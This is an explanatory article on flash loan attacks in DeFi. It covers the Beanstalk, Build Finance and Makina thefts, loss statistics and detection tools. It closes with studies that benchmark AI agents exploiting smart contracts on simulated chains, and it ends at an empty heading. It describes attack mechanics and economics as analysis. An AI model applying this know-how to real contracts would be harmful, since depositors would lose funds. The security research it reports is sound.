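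Suppose an exchange pool contains $100 of Beans and $100 of another stablecoin. A thief who takes everything can spend the other stablecoin, but the Beans have value only while people trust Beanstalk and there is a pool to sell them in. The Beanstalk theft destroyed both the trust and the pool. In this example, depositors could fairly say they had lost $200, though the thief gained only about $100.

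### Borrowed votes at MakerDAO, bought votes at Build Finance

A flash loan had already decided a vote 18 months earlier, with much less damage. In October 2020, B.Protocol, a project that wanted access to MakerDAO's price data, flash-borrowed 50,000 ETH. It used the ether as collateral to borrow about 13,000 MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, worth some $7 million. It voted to approve its own request, then returned the MKR and the ether in the same transaction.

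Nobody lost money, as the request was harmless. MakerDAO also had a waiting period between approving a change and putting it into effect, so a malicious proposal would have had to survive that wait after its supporter had returned the votes. MakerDAO responded by lengthening the wait, and its voting contract now has the same-block restriction described earlier.

In February 2022, a member of Build Finance took control of it without using a flash loan. Build Finance was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that manages a shared treasury through token votes, and it funded new crypto projects. The member gathered enough BUILD tokens to outvote everyone else. Their first proposal to take over token issuance failed, but the second passed. They then created more than a billion new BUILD tokens, sold what the treasury held and made about 160 ETH, or $470,000.

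Let T be the money someone can take from a treasury, C the cost of buying a majority and R what the tokens still fetch after the theft. Buying control is profitable if

T + R > C

R is usually close to zero because a looted organization's tokens have few buyers. The attack is therefore profitable only when a majority costs less than the treasury holds, which can happen when a token has lost most of its value or when few members vote. A flash loan reduces C to the loan fee and gas, which exposes treasuries that would be too expensive to capture by buying votes. A DAO that blocks flash loans is still vulnerable to an attacker who buys a majority.

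### Votes recorded in advance, and time to object

A DAO can keep flash-borrowed tokens out of a vote by counting only the tokens each account held at a block before voting began, when the flash borrower didn't yet have them. Wango and colleagues note that this also shuts out honest people who bought tokens after that block. Many DAOs record the balances outside the blockchain to save gas, which requires trusting whoever records them.

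Recording token balances before a vote doesn't stop someone who owns the tokens when the DAO records them, as in the Build Finance takeover. It also doesn't stop someone who borrows the tokens through an ordinary overcollateralized loan, because they can keep them for as long as they like. The borrower needs enough collateral, but can repay the loan and get it back after the vote.

To make this more expensive, Wango and colleagues propose counting balances at many past blocks:

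votes = w₀t₀ + w₁t₁ + … + wₘtₘ

Each t is the number of tokens an account held at one of those blocks, and each w is the weight the DAO gives that block. With 100 blocks and a weight of 0.01 for each, a person who held 1,000 tokens throughout has 1,000 votes, while someone who held 10,000 tokens at only the last block has 100 votes. The DAO can change the weights by a vote, so an attacker who wins one vote could rewrite them.

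Curve, a large exchange for stablecoins, makes voters lock up their tokens instead. Locking 1,000 tokens for the maximum of four years gives 1,000 votes, and locking them for one year gives 250. The number of votes falls as the end of the lock approaches. Locking keeps out flash borrowers, and Wango and colleagues found no successful flash loan attack on Curve's voting. But members can't sell while their tokens are locked, and the people willing to lock up the most for the longest gain most of the influence.

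A delay between approval and execution gives members time to read the code, withdraw their money or cancel the change. It fails if nobody is watching or if the members have no way to cancel. It also slows urgent repairs, which is why protocols include emergency exceptions like Beanstalk's.

Attackers look for those exceptions. UPCX, a payments project, made users wait one to three days for withdrawals and seven days for approved proposals, but its administrators could act immediately. According to Wango and colleagues, someone gained control of an administrator's account in April 2025, replaced the withdrawal code and took 18.4 million tokens, worth $70 million.

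Beanstalk dealt with its own exception by giving the final decision to a multisignature wallet, an account that can act only when several people have signed. The signers can stop a malicious proposal that has won the vote, but depositors must trust them and their ability to keep their keys safe. Beanstalk's automatic voting was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### A fund that miscounted its own assets

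Makina runs investment funds on the blockchain. One of them issues DUSD, a token that represents a share in the fund. Makina calculates the price of a share in the usual way:

share price = value of the fund's assets / number of shares

Makina's contracts valued some of those assets using the current balances of exchange pools on Curve. Anyone could make the contracts recalculate the share price, even in the middle of a transaction. bZx had made the same mistake six years earlier, but in Makina's case the false prices reached the victim through a fund's accounts.

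In the Makina attack of January 20, 2026, which AI models have since reproduced in simulation, the attacker borrowed $280 million through flash loans. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* lists $160.6 million from Morpho and $119.4 million from Aave. While the borrowed money was in the Curve pools, the fund appeared to own $67.9 million instead of $51.6 million, and its share price rose from 1.01 to 1.33. A pool that exchanged the fund's shares, called DUSD, for USDC used that price, so it paid too much for each share.

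The borrowed sum was 55 times the $5.1 million in USDC that the pool held, but the theft could not exceed the pool's holdings. Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* puts the loss at the whole $5.1 million. The theft yielded 1,299 ETH, worth about $4.13 million. Most of the difference probably went to fees and to losses from such large trades, like the 319 ETH that the sUSD attacker overpaid. Only the people who had supplied that pool lost money, not other holders of DUSD.

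Five firms had audited Makina a total of six times, according to Rekt's *Makina*, an anonymous account. One of them, Cantina, ran a contest in which hackers could win money by breaking Makina's contracts, but its rules excluded losses from manipulated pool prices. The fund moved into Curve pools after the contest ended. An audit covers only the code and risks in its scope at the time, so a protocol that can invest in new places without new code can take on risks that no auditor has examined.

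Averaged prices would have helped here, as they would have at bZx. A limit on how far the share price can move in one update would also have helped, since a diversified dollar fund cannot legitimately gain 32% in a few seconds. But averages and limits also delay the response to real losses. If the fund's assets fall by a tenth and the share price takes an hour to follow, people who withdraw early avoid the loss, as they can in a lending pool with bad debt.

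Monitoring software from the security firm Hypernative detected an attempted attack one block before the theft, giving Makina's staff about 12 seconds to respond. They paused the funds after the theft, which prevented further losses.

### Who ended up with Makina's money

The person who worked out the Makina attack got nothing because an MEV bot front-ran them, as bots do to ordinary arbitrage trades. According to Rekt, the attacker deployed their contract in one block, and the bot ran its own copy in the next. QuillAudits' *Makina's $4M Hack* (2026) at first said the original attacker took most of the proceeds, but its later account of the recovery agrees with Rekt that a block builder had them.

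The bot's transaction sent all 1,299 ETH to the builder. About a fifth then went to the validator that proposed the block.

| Recipient | Received | Returned | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEV builder | 1,023 ETH | about 921 ETH | about 102 ETH |
| Validator | 276 ETH | 157 ETH | 119 ETH |

AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026) reports that the builder returned its share within two days, less a 10% bounty, under a safe harbor program, in which a protocol promises to reward people who rescue money from an attack and return it. The validator returned only part of its share and kept more than the builder's bounty. Including money that Makina recovered from later arbitrage, users got back over $3.65 million. QuillAudits reports that 89% of users had recovered everything within a week. Makina and its fund manager promised to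 repay the remaining losses from future revenue.

Makina told the builder it did not believe the builder had taken the money intentionally. That was a polite way to open a negotiation, but it is also plausible. A bot can copy any profitable transaction without checking whether the profit is stolen, and nobody could have reviewed the trade in the 12 seconds between blocks. If that is what happened, software took $4 million from Makina's users without anyone deciding to steal it.

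Makina got most of the money back because the recipients had reasons to negotiate. Rekt reports that Makina had leads on their identities, and a builder or validator needs to stay in business. An anonymous agent that can abandon its address has neither reason.

The same thing had happened at Curve in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that a trader known as c0ffeebabe.eth, whose bot normally looked for arbitrage, took $5.4 million before the attackers could. The trader returned the money after Curve made contact.

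An attacker whose method is copied can still keep some of the money. In November 2026, an attack on sBOLD, an investment vault run by K3 Capital, diverted $3.42 million in eight minutes, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum*. A bot that copied the attack withdrew $1.91 million of this, leaving at most about $1.5 million for the original attacker. The bot spent much of its share to get its transactions into blocks first, and block builders received $1.78 million, more than the original attacker.

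## Counts of attacks: how much was stolen and how far flash loans were the cause

bZx, Beanstalk and Makina are well-documented cases, but three cases can't show how common flash loan attacks are or how much they usually take. Remo Stieger, formerly of the firm SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, and Tim Hall of the University of Winchester tried to count them all. They searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains between February 2020 and July 2024 and published the results in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. The totals below come from Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, and the averages follow from them.

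| | Attacks | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash loan attacks | 72 | $1.211 billion | $16.8 million |
| Other DeFi attacks | 182 | $5.357 billion | $29.4 million |
| All DeFi attacks | 254 | $6.568 billion | $25.9 million |

Flash loan attacks made up 28% of the attacks but only 18.44% of the losses. Losses ranged from $80,000 to $197 million, so the average is a poor guide to what an attacker could expect. Attacks that took at least $10 million accounted for over 88% of the money, and all the smaller ones together took less than $146 million. More than 80% of the damage occurred on Ethereum.

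Stieger and Hall divided the attacks into those that manipulate a price and those that exploit a flaw in a protocol's own rules. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. Four types of attack caused over 81% of all losses:

- manipulation of price oracles
- reentrancy, in which the attacker's contract calls the victim's contract again before the victim has updated its records
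- misuse of functions for donating assets to a protocol
- a single $181 million governance attack, on Beanstalk

The shift toward logic flaws depends heavily on a few large cases. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that the lending protocol Euler lost $197 million to a logic flaw in March 2023. Logic flaws cost at most $666 million in the later period, which is 55% of the total for both periods, so Euler accounts for at least about 30% of that loss.

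Stieger and Hall call flash loan attacks significant "but not existential", partly because losses exceeded 0.5% of the value borrowed in only one six-month period. The value borrowed is a weak yardstick because it counts the same money each time a pool lends it. Comparing losses with deposits would be more useful, since deposits are what attackers can steal.

### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

The largest thefts since the study ended needed no borrowed capital. By November 28, 2026, DefiLlama (2026), a site that tracks DeFi data, had listed $8.837 billion in losses from 372 incidents that year. The exchange Binance lost $6.36 billion of that. According to International Business Times Australia's *Binance Hack Explained*, the attacker seems to have got in through an engineer's laptop and then made Binance's signing system approve transfers on ten blockchains within about half an hour.

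*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts losses at $8.74 billion by October 31, or $2.38 billion without Binance, and attributes most of the losses outside Binance to stolen keys and bridge failures. If "most" means more than half, then all other kinds of attack, including all those that used flash loans, caused at most $1.19 billion in losses, or about 14% of the total.

The theft of rsETH described earlier was one of the bridge failures. The attackers took over some of the servers that supplied the bridge with data and flooded others with traffic, according to altFINS's *DeFi Hacks 2026* (2026). The pattern was similar in November, when eleven wallet breaches caused 77% of the month's $268.2 million in losses, according to a count by the security firm CertiK cited in Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026). By comparison, an October flash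 loan attack on the governance of the project X100 took $4.75 million, according to DefiLlama.

In 2025, one theft from the exchange Bybit made up roughly 40% of the money stolen, and three thefts made up more than two thirds (Fortune, 2025). The share that came from stolen keys depends on whether the count includes exchanges. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* attributes 88% of the amount stolen in the first quarter to attacks using private keys, while a review by the security firm Immunefi, which leaves out centralized exchanges, puts the share at 8.1% for the full year.

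CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* reports more of Immunefi's figures:

| Cause | Earlier share of DeFi losses | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loan attacks | 54% (2020) | under 1% |
| Bridge failures | 73% (2022) | 3% |
| Stolen keys | 28.7% (2022) | 8.1% |
| Logic flaws | not given | 89.1% |

The categories must overlap, because bridges and stolen keys add up to more than 100% for 2022.

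The fall in flash loan attacks to under 1% also depends on how attacks are labelled. In November 2025, an attacker drained about $128 million from Balancer on six networks in under half an hour. Immunefi counts this as a logic flaw, a small rounding error that eleven audits had missed. Chan, Lam and Shipp attribute the size of the loss to flash loans in *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss*. Stieger and Hall count an attack that combines a logic flaw with a flash loan as a flash loan attack, so their figures can't be combined with Immunefi's to show a single trend.

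Even so, flash loan losses have probably fallen since 2022. Immunefi's total for all DeFi losses dropped from $2.62 billion that year to $534 million in 2024. The 2024 total limits how much flash loan attacks could have taken that year, however those attacks are defined.

### Why the totals disagree

Trackers' estimates differ even for the largest theft. DefiLlama's figure for the Binance theft is $448 million higher than the analytics firm Chainalysis's estimate of $5.912 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The difference is larger than any other theft on Frances's list for the year.

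They also disagree about what to count. The security firm PeckShield put November's crypto losses at $268.8 million, but Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* shows that about half of this was stolen from a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The thieves moved money from the bank's own account to other financial institutions and may have later converted it into cryptocurrency. DefiLlama's running total rose by only about $97 million between October 31 and November 28.

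For flash loan attacks alone, Alhaidari and colleagues cite losses of $968 million, well below Stieger and Hall's total. *FlashShield* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts 135 reported cases by November 2025. If both counts used the same definition, 63 of those cases would have occurred in the 16 months to that date, three times the earlier rate. A broader definition in *FlashShield* could also explain much of the difference between the counts.

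Sources often disagree about what stolen tokens were worth. Li and colleagues estimate that the May 2021 attack on PancakeBunny, a project that invested users' deposits, took $200 million, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-thieves Hit DeFi Platform Again* puts the loss at close to $3 million. Stieger and Hall must have used a figure below $200 million or left the case out, because the largest attack they list took $197 million.

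The size of a recorded loss can depend heavily on how the stolen tokens are valued, as two thefts from November 2026 in DefiLlama's list show. In one, a thief stole about 1.4 million LYX tokens from users of the LUKSO network. DefiLlama records a loss of $496,000, but the thief exchanged the tokens for ether worth about $95,000. In the other, an attacker took 5.2 million XMR1 tokens from the Wagyu project and sold about 370,000 of them for $13.51 million, which almost wiped out the token's price. DefiLlama records only the proceeds of the sale, but all the stolen tokens would have been worth $190 million at the average price the thief received.

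Losses can also exceed the attacker's gain. If Stieger and Hall had counted only the $76 million the Beanstalk attacker kept, instead of the full loss, their total for all flash loan attacks would be about 9% lower. The amount stolen can also leave out later harm. According to Chowdhary, the exchange Bunni closed in October 2025 because it couldn't afford to relaunch securely after an $8.4 million flash loan exploit.

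The totals omit some losses because several entries in DefiLlama's November list have no amount, usually because the victim hadn't disclosed one. The number of incidents is even less reliable than the amount stolen. Frances found 325 incidents in the first ten months of 2026, up from 120 a year earlier, but a list that includes a theft as small as $2,260 will grow whenever its editors search more thoroughly.

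### Would the attack have happened without the loan?

Three Bank of England staff members, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, argue in *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023) that flash loans let hackers greatly enlarge an attack for only the price of gas. Early records support their concern. The Block reported in 2021 that exploits had used 51% of the money flash-borrowed from Aave up to that point and 86.6% from Uniswap, but only 4.4% from dYdX.

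*Flash Loan Attacks*, a guide from the security firm Hacken, disagrees with the Bank of England staff about where to put the blame: "Flash loans are not the vulnerability. They are the amplifier." The two largely agree about what happens in an attack. Where the blame belongs depends on what the attacker could have done with only their own money.

Some attacks need a minimum amount of capital. An attacker with 1% of Beanstalk's votes would have gained nothing, because the proposal would have failed. In the 2021 attack on yDAI, an investment fund for Dai, the attacker flash-borrowed $1.9 billion from Aave, plus more from dYdX, to move the price of Dai in one Curve pool. Someone with $1,000 would barely have changed that price.

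In other attacks, the loan determines how much the attacker can take. In July 2026 someone took $6.04 million from two investment vaults run by Summer.fi, a DeFi protocol. The company's own investigation, summarized in NPinvestor's *Summer.fi*, found that the attacker spent about three months collecting tokens recorded at more than their market value, then donated them to a part of the vaults that Summer.fi was closing. The vaults still counted that part among their assets, so the donation raised the share price and the attacker redeemed shares for more than they were worth.

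Summer.fi denies that this was a typical flash loan attack, because the loans provided temporary cash and did not create the flaw. That is true, but the cash still mattered. If the share price rises by a fraction r, someone who holds shares worth S gains

gain = r · S − cost of raising the price

If the shares rose 10% in value, for example, an attacker would need more than $60 million worth of them to gain $6 million. Someone with $1,000 in shares would gain at most $100, which would hardly justify three months of preparation.

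A poor attacker could have managed the 2024 theft from Hedgey, a service that distributes tokens for other projects, without a loan. Alhaidari and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The attacker flash-borrowed money from Balancer and deposited it with Hedgey to fund a token distribution.
2. Hedgey's contract gave the attacker permission to withdraw the same amount.
3. The attacker cancelled the distribution and received a refund.
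4. The contract failed to revoke the permission, so the attacker could withdraw the amount a second time, from other people's deposits.

This brought in nearly $2 million of the $44.7 million lost in total. The method, as described, did not require a large first deposit. Someone with $1,000 could have deposited it, collected the refund and stolen another $1,000, then repeated the process with $2,000. Doubling the amount each time, they would have stolen just over $2 million after 11 rounds.

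| Attack | What the borrowed money did | What a poor attacker could have done without it |
|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk | Supplied enough votes to win | Nothing |
| yDAI | Moved the price in a large pool | Almost nothing |
| Summer.fi | Provided cash, probably to buy more shares | Taken a small sum |
| Hedgey | Made the first withdrawal large | Taken about as much in 11 rounds |

Cao and colleagues add that a failed flash loan attack costs only the transaction fee. But a rich attacker using their own money has the same protection, because it comes from atomicity. Flash loans let more people attempt attacks that need millions of dollars.

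Flash loans are impossible on the XRP Ledger, another blockchain, because a transaction there can't contain nested calls between smart contracts, according to BTC-ECHO's *XRP-Paukenschlag*. This restriction prevents flash loan attacks, but it also prevents people from using the loans for lawful arbitrage, liquidations and collateral swaps. We can't tell from the ledger's record how far flash loans cause attacks, because its DeFi market has been small and offered attackers little to steal.

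Ethereum and similar networks provide better evidence. Flash lending grew to more than $2 trillion in 2024 by Mandin's count, while Immunefi's total for DeFi losses fell. Losses should have risen too if the supply of loans determined them. CryptoSlate attributes the decline in flash loan attacks to averaged prices, external oracles and protection against reentrancy. Fixing the flaws that attackers exploit is therefore a better way to prevent attacks than limiting loans, even though many attackers couldn't exploit those flaws profitably without a loan.

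### Software that detects or blocks attacks

*Strengthening DeFi Security* (Wu, 2024) presents FlashDeFier, a tool that searches contract code for ways to manipulate prices across several contracts before anyone exploits them. Huang and colleagues object that many contracts have no published source code. Their tool, FlashShield, uses a neural network to detect attacks.

Alhaidari and colleagues built FlashGuard to stop attacks in progress. It reads pending transactions in the mempool and compares the functions they call with patterns from known attacks. When it finds a match, it privately sends a tiny transaction that changes the state of the targeted contract. If this transaction runs first, the attack fails and reverts. A simple profit threshold wouldn't distinguish attacks from lawful arbitrage, which can also earn millions.

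They tested FlashGuard on 20 past attacks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time to detect an attack | 150 milliseconds |
| Average time to disrupt it | 411 milliseconds |
| Accuracy | over 99.93% |
| False positives | 0.074% |
| Losses it might have prevented | $405.71 million |

That is fast enough for Ethereum, where blocks are 12 seconds apart. False positives are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. A false positive rate of 0.074% would produce about 7,400 false alarms across the roughly 10 million flash loans that Mandin counted in 2024. Stieger and Hall found about 16 attacks a year, so there would be more than 400 false alarms for each real attack. A protocol that monitored only its own contracts would get far fewer false alarms, but each one could disrupt a customer's transaction.

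FlashGuard also has to detect the attack in time. An attacker can avoid detection by sending the transaction privately to a block builder, as most arbitrage bots already do. Base has no public mempool to monitor, although Alhaidari and colleagues say the system can work there. The $405.71 million is therefore best read as an upper limit for those 20 attacks, because it assumes that FlashGuard detected each one and got its own transaction in first.

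Defenders have more time when an attack takes several transactions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks between 2018 and 2022, found that 56% were not atomic, meaning they took more than one transaction. Even an atomic theft can leave earlier signs. The Summer.fi attacker funded wallets three months in advance, though a newly funded wallet is rarely suspicious by itself.

A limit on withdrawals can reduce losses even if no one has detected the attack. In November 2026 someone used an accounting flaw to withdraw $2.23 million from Arcus Perps, a trading platform. According to DefiLlama, a limit on how fast money could leave through the platform's bridge blocked requests for another $3 million, and Arcus later reversed those requests. Such a limit can also delay honest customers, especially when many want to withdraw at once.

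## Experiments with AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts

Flash lenders will lend to anyone, so most would-be attackers can get capital but lack a flaw to exploit. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether AI agents can find one. The agents are language models that can read a contract's code, write programs and run them. The tests ran on simulated blockchains, so nobody lost real money.

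### Simulated thefts from contracts that attackers had already robbed

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, as a project of two research training programs, MATS and Anthropic Fellows. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Xiao and colleagues left out attacks that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. Each run has four steps:

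1. The test software copies the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block.
2. The agent receives the contract's code and balances, along with 1,000,000 ETH or BNB (BSC's own currency) to spend.
3. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it.
4. The test software runs the program. The exploit succeeds if the agent finishes with at least 0.1 ETH or BNB more than it started with.

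Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Between them they exploited 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

This is revenue, and it is almost no guide to profit. Every contract in the test had a known flaw, but a real attacker also has to pay to search many contracts without one. The models may also have read about some of the attacks during training, because security researchers publish detailed accounts of them.

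To reduce the second problem, Xiao and colleagues separately counted the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for at most $4.6 million.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. That is true of their sample, which excludes thefts that used stolen keys.

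### How few contracts make up the totals

Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 totaled about $370,000. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from FPC, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it drained every pool with the same weakness. Without FPC, Opus 4.5's total for contracts after its cutoff falls from $3.7 million to about $200,000.

The same thing happened in an earlier test. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, gave 36 past attacks to a system called A1, which lets a language model test an exploit, read the error messages and try again up to five times. They ran six models twice on each case. At least one run succeeded in 26 cases. The successful exploits totaled $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from one contract, Uranium.

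Profits from real attacks are also very unequal. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 attacks and found a median profit of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million.

| Data | Total | Share from the largest cases | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, after the cutoffs | $4.6 million | 92% from two | about $22,000 |
| A1 | $9.33 million | 92% from one | about $29,000 |
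| CyberChainBench, real attackers' profits | $1.1 billion | 47% from one | about $1.1 million |

Xiao and colleagues report that simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. This trend is hard to interpret because most of the final figure depends on whether an agent solved FPC and how thoroughly it drained the pools. The rise in the share of contracts exploited, from 2% to 56% over the same year, is better evidence that the agents improved.

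An agent that finds a flaw may not take all the money the flaw exposes. The real attacker on SafeMoon, a token project, made about $8.6 million, but A1's best result on SafeMoon was $10,339. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find flaws and left maximizing revenue for later work.

### The cost of searching 2,849 contracts

Xiao and colleagues also searched contracts with no known flaws. From the 9.4 million contracts that developers put on BSC between April and October 2025, they kept only the 2,849 tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in exchange pools. On October 3, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 made one attempt at each. Both found two flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue.

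GPT-5 was the cheaper model to run:

| | Whole search | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Fees for using the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Net gain | $218 | $109 |

Let p be the share of contracts in which the agent finds a flaw, R the average revenue from a flaw and c the cost of scanning one contract. Then

profit per contract = p · R − c

Here p is 2/2,849, or about 0.07%, R is $1,847 and c is $1.22, so the search made about 8 cents per contract. A 6% drop in revenue would have eliminated that profit, even before counting gas, servers and the researchers' time. Revenue can change by much more than that. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500 in October but would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when the pools held more money.

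Other people exploited both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue, an anonymous white-hat hacker (someone who exploits flaws to protect the owners) took the money at risk in one contract and returned it. An attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agents found its flaw. An agent that acted immediately might have taken the money first in both cases. But if it had taken only the larger sum, the search would have cost about $1,000 more than it earned.

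Gervais and Zhou model this kind of race. They assume that an attacker and a defender use the same software, that each wins half the time, and that the defender earns a bounty equal to a fraction b of the money at risk, V:

attacker's expected profit per scan = p · V/2 − c

defender's expected profit per scan = p · b · V/2 − c

With p at 0.1%, c at $3 and b at 10%, the attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth $6,000, while the defender breaks even at $60,000. Gervais and Zhou warn that this gap could make defensive scanning unsustainable.

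At the costs and success rate of the GPT-5 search, an attacker with one equally good rival would break even if the flaws were worth an average of $3,476 each. They averaged $1,847, so the attacker would expect to lose about $1,600 on the whole search.

The warning applies to outsiders who scan for bounties. A developer who scans a contract before releasing it has no rival and protects all of V. Under the same assumptions, the scan is worth paying for if the contract will hold more than $3,000, half the attacker's break-even value.

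Searching for flaws is getting cheaper for both attackers and defenders. Xiao and colleagues found that each new generation of Claude models needed on average 22% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, to produce a working exploit. The cost of a whole search may not fall by 22%, because most of the money goes on contracts where the agent finds nothing.

An agent also has to find the flaw before someone else does. Gervais and Zhou's summary gives an 86% to 89% chance of success when the scan starts immediately and 6% to 21% when it starts a week late. The first range is only the chance that the software finishes in time, while the second also includes the chance that it finds an exploit at all. When both figures include finding an exploit, a week's delay lowers the chance for the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, from 46.5% to 21%, a much smaller drop than the summary suggests.

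The estimates come from only 19 past flaws. Gervais and Zhou write that half of these stayed open for more than 24 days, but their simulation results are consistent with a figure of 24 hours.

### Newer models and stricter tests

OpenAI and Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, released the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 flaws from 40 security audits and separately tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents did worse at finding flaws. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

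EVMbench runs on an empty local blockchain with no real deposits or trading pools, so it has no meaningful dollar total. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells security audits, judged that at least four of the flaws classed as serious could not be exploited. It also said the leading models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided that problem by using 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model it tested. The best agent at finding flaws identified 13 of the 20 it was graded on. But when five agents tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

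The agents in that test had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Peng and colleagues saw them give up after failed transactions, misunderstand how other contracts would respond, and fail to combine flash loans and other steps in an order that worked. This finding contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle.

Less than three months later, Anthropic published a very different result in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They compared only Anthropic's models, using an updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026, later than all the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, exploited all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. It was the only model that could exploit Makina.

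The models improved between the two tests, but the rules also differed. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each contract, and the 12 attacks were not the same set as Peng and colleagues' 22. The two results don't show how much of the change came from better models.

The $35 million can't be compared directly with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts changed. Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with only 12 contracts, a single lucrative contract can change that estimate considerably. The perfect score is clearer evidence because it includes an attack that no model could have memorized and originally needed $280 million in flash loans.

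CyberChainBench followed in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million across 200 past attacks, at an average cost of $2.39 per case. That is about $120,000 per dollar of fees, but no attacker could expect such a return, because the agent was given the function that contained the flaw and the type of flaw. Even with that help, its average score was only 43.7%, where 100% means matching the real attacker's profit in every case.

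A much cheaper model came surprisingly close to GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case.

### A million ether to start with

SCONE-bench's starting balance of 1,000,000 ETH would be worth $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion at the prices in Gervais and Zhou's cases, and 1,000,000 BNB would be worth about $270 million to $650 million. Gervais and Zhou gave A1's agents a tenth as much ETH or BNB, plus 10 million units of each of two stablecoins, so that the agents wouldn't need flash loans.

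Flash loans on Ethereum have come close to supplying even the larger sum. The Beanstalk attacker borrowed about $1 billion and the yDAI attacker more than $1.9 billion.

Most exploits need far less than the 1,000,000 BNB, because the pools they trade against are small. Under the constant-product rule, spending $500 quadruples the price of a token whose only pool holds $1,000, half of it in dollars. The smallest tokens in Xiao and colleagues' search had about $1,000 in liquidity, so nearly all of the BNB would have been useless there.

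Some exploits need no capital. *EvoPoC* (2026), which presents another system for generating exploits, describes a case where the flaw gives the attacker the tokens to sell. The two new flaws found in Xiao and colleagues' search were probably similar, since one contract credited callers with extra tokens and the other let anyone collect its fees.

The price of a flash loan is rarely an obstacle. At a fee of 0.05%, an exploit worth $1,847 could cover the fee on a loan of up to about $3.7 million, ignoring gas. But borrowing makes the programming harder. The agent must find a lender with the right token on the right network, write a contract to receive the loan, and fit the whole attack into one transaction small enough for a block. An agent that can exploit a flaw with money already in its account might fail to do so with a flash loan.

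A flash loan can't fund an exploit that requires leaving the money somewhere after the transaction ends. Suppose a faulty contract pays $100,000 too much to anyone who deposits $1 million and withdraws it the next day. An agent that starts with 1,000,000 ETH can collect the $100,000, but a flash borrower can't, because it has to repay the $1 million in the same transaction.

The agent's own money has to cover

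K = the most money tied up between transactions − money the attack has already raised

In the example, K is $1 million. K can be small even for an attack that lasts for days. In the first bZx attack, a sale raised enough to repay the flash loan immediately, and the Beanstalk attacker needed only about $200,000 before the day of the vote. The earlier finding that 56% of attacks took more than one transaction therefore overstates how many a flash borrower could not carry out.

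A1 runs each exploit as a single contract call, so its successful exploits can fit into one transaction if the network's gas limit allows. Flash loans could in principle have funded them. Because of this design, A1 could not solve a case that required time to pass between steps.

SCONE-bench scores an exploit by the agent's final balance, so some of the 207 successful exploits may have needed capital for longer than one transaction, which a flash loan cannot provide. Rerunning them with only gas money and access to flash loans would show how many did.

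The large balance could also make some attacks look safer than they are. Nobody else trades on the simulated blockchain, so an agent could push up a price, wait long enough to distort a 30-minute average, and reverse its trade at almost no loss. On a real exchange, other traders would correct the price at the manipulator's expense.

For exploits that fit into one transaction, the starting balance probably inflates the results much less than its size suggests. An agent with only enough money for gas could earn nothing from exploits that need several transactions.

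### Rivals, monitoring and cashing out

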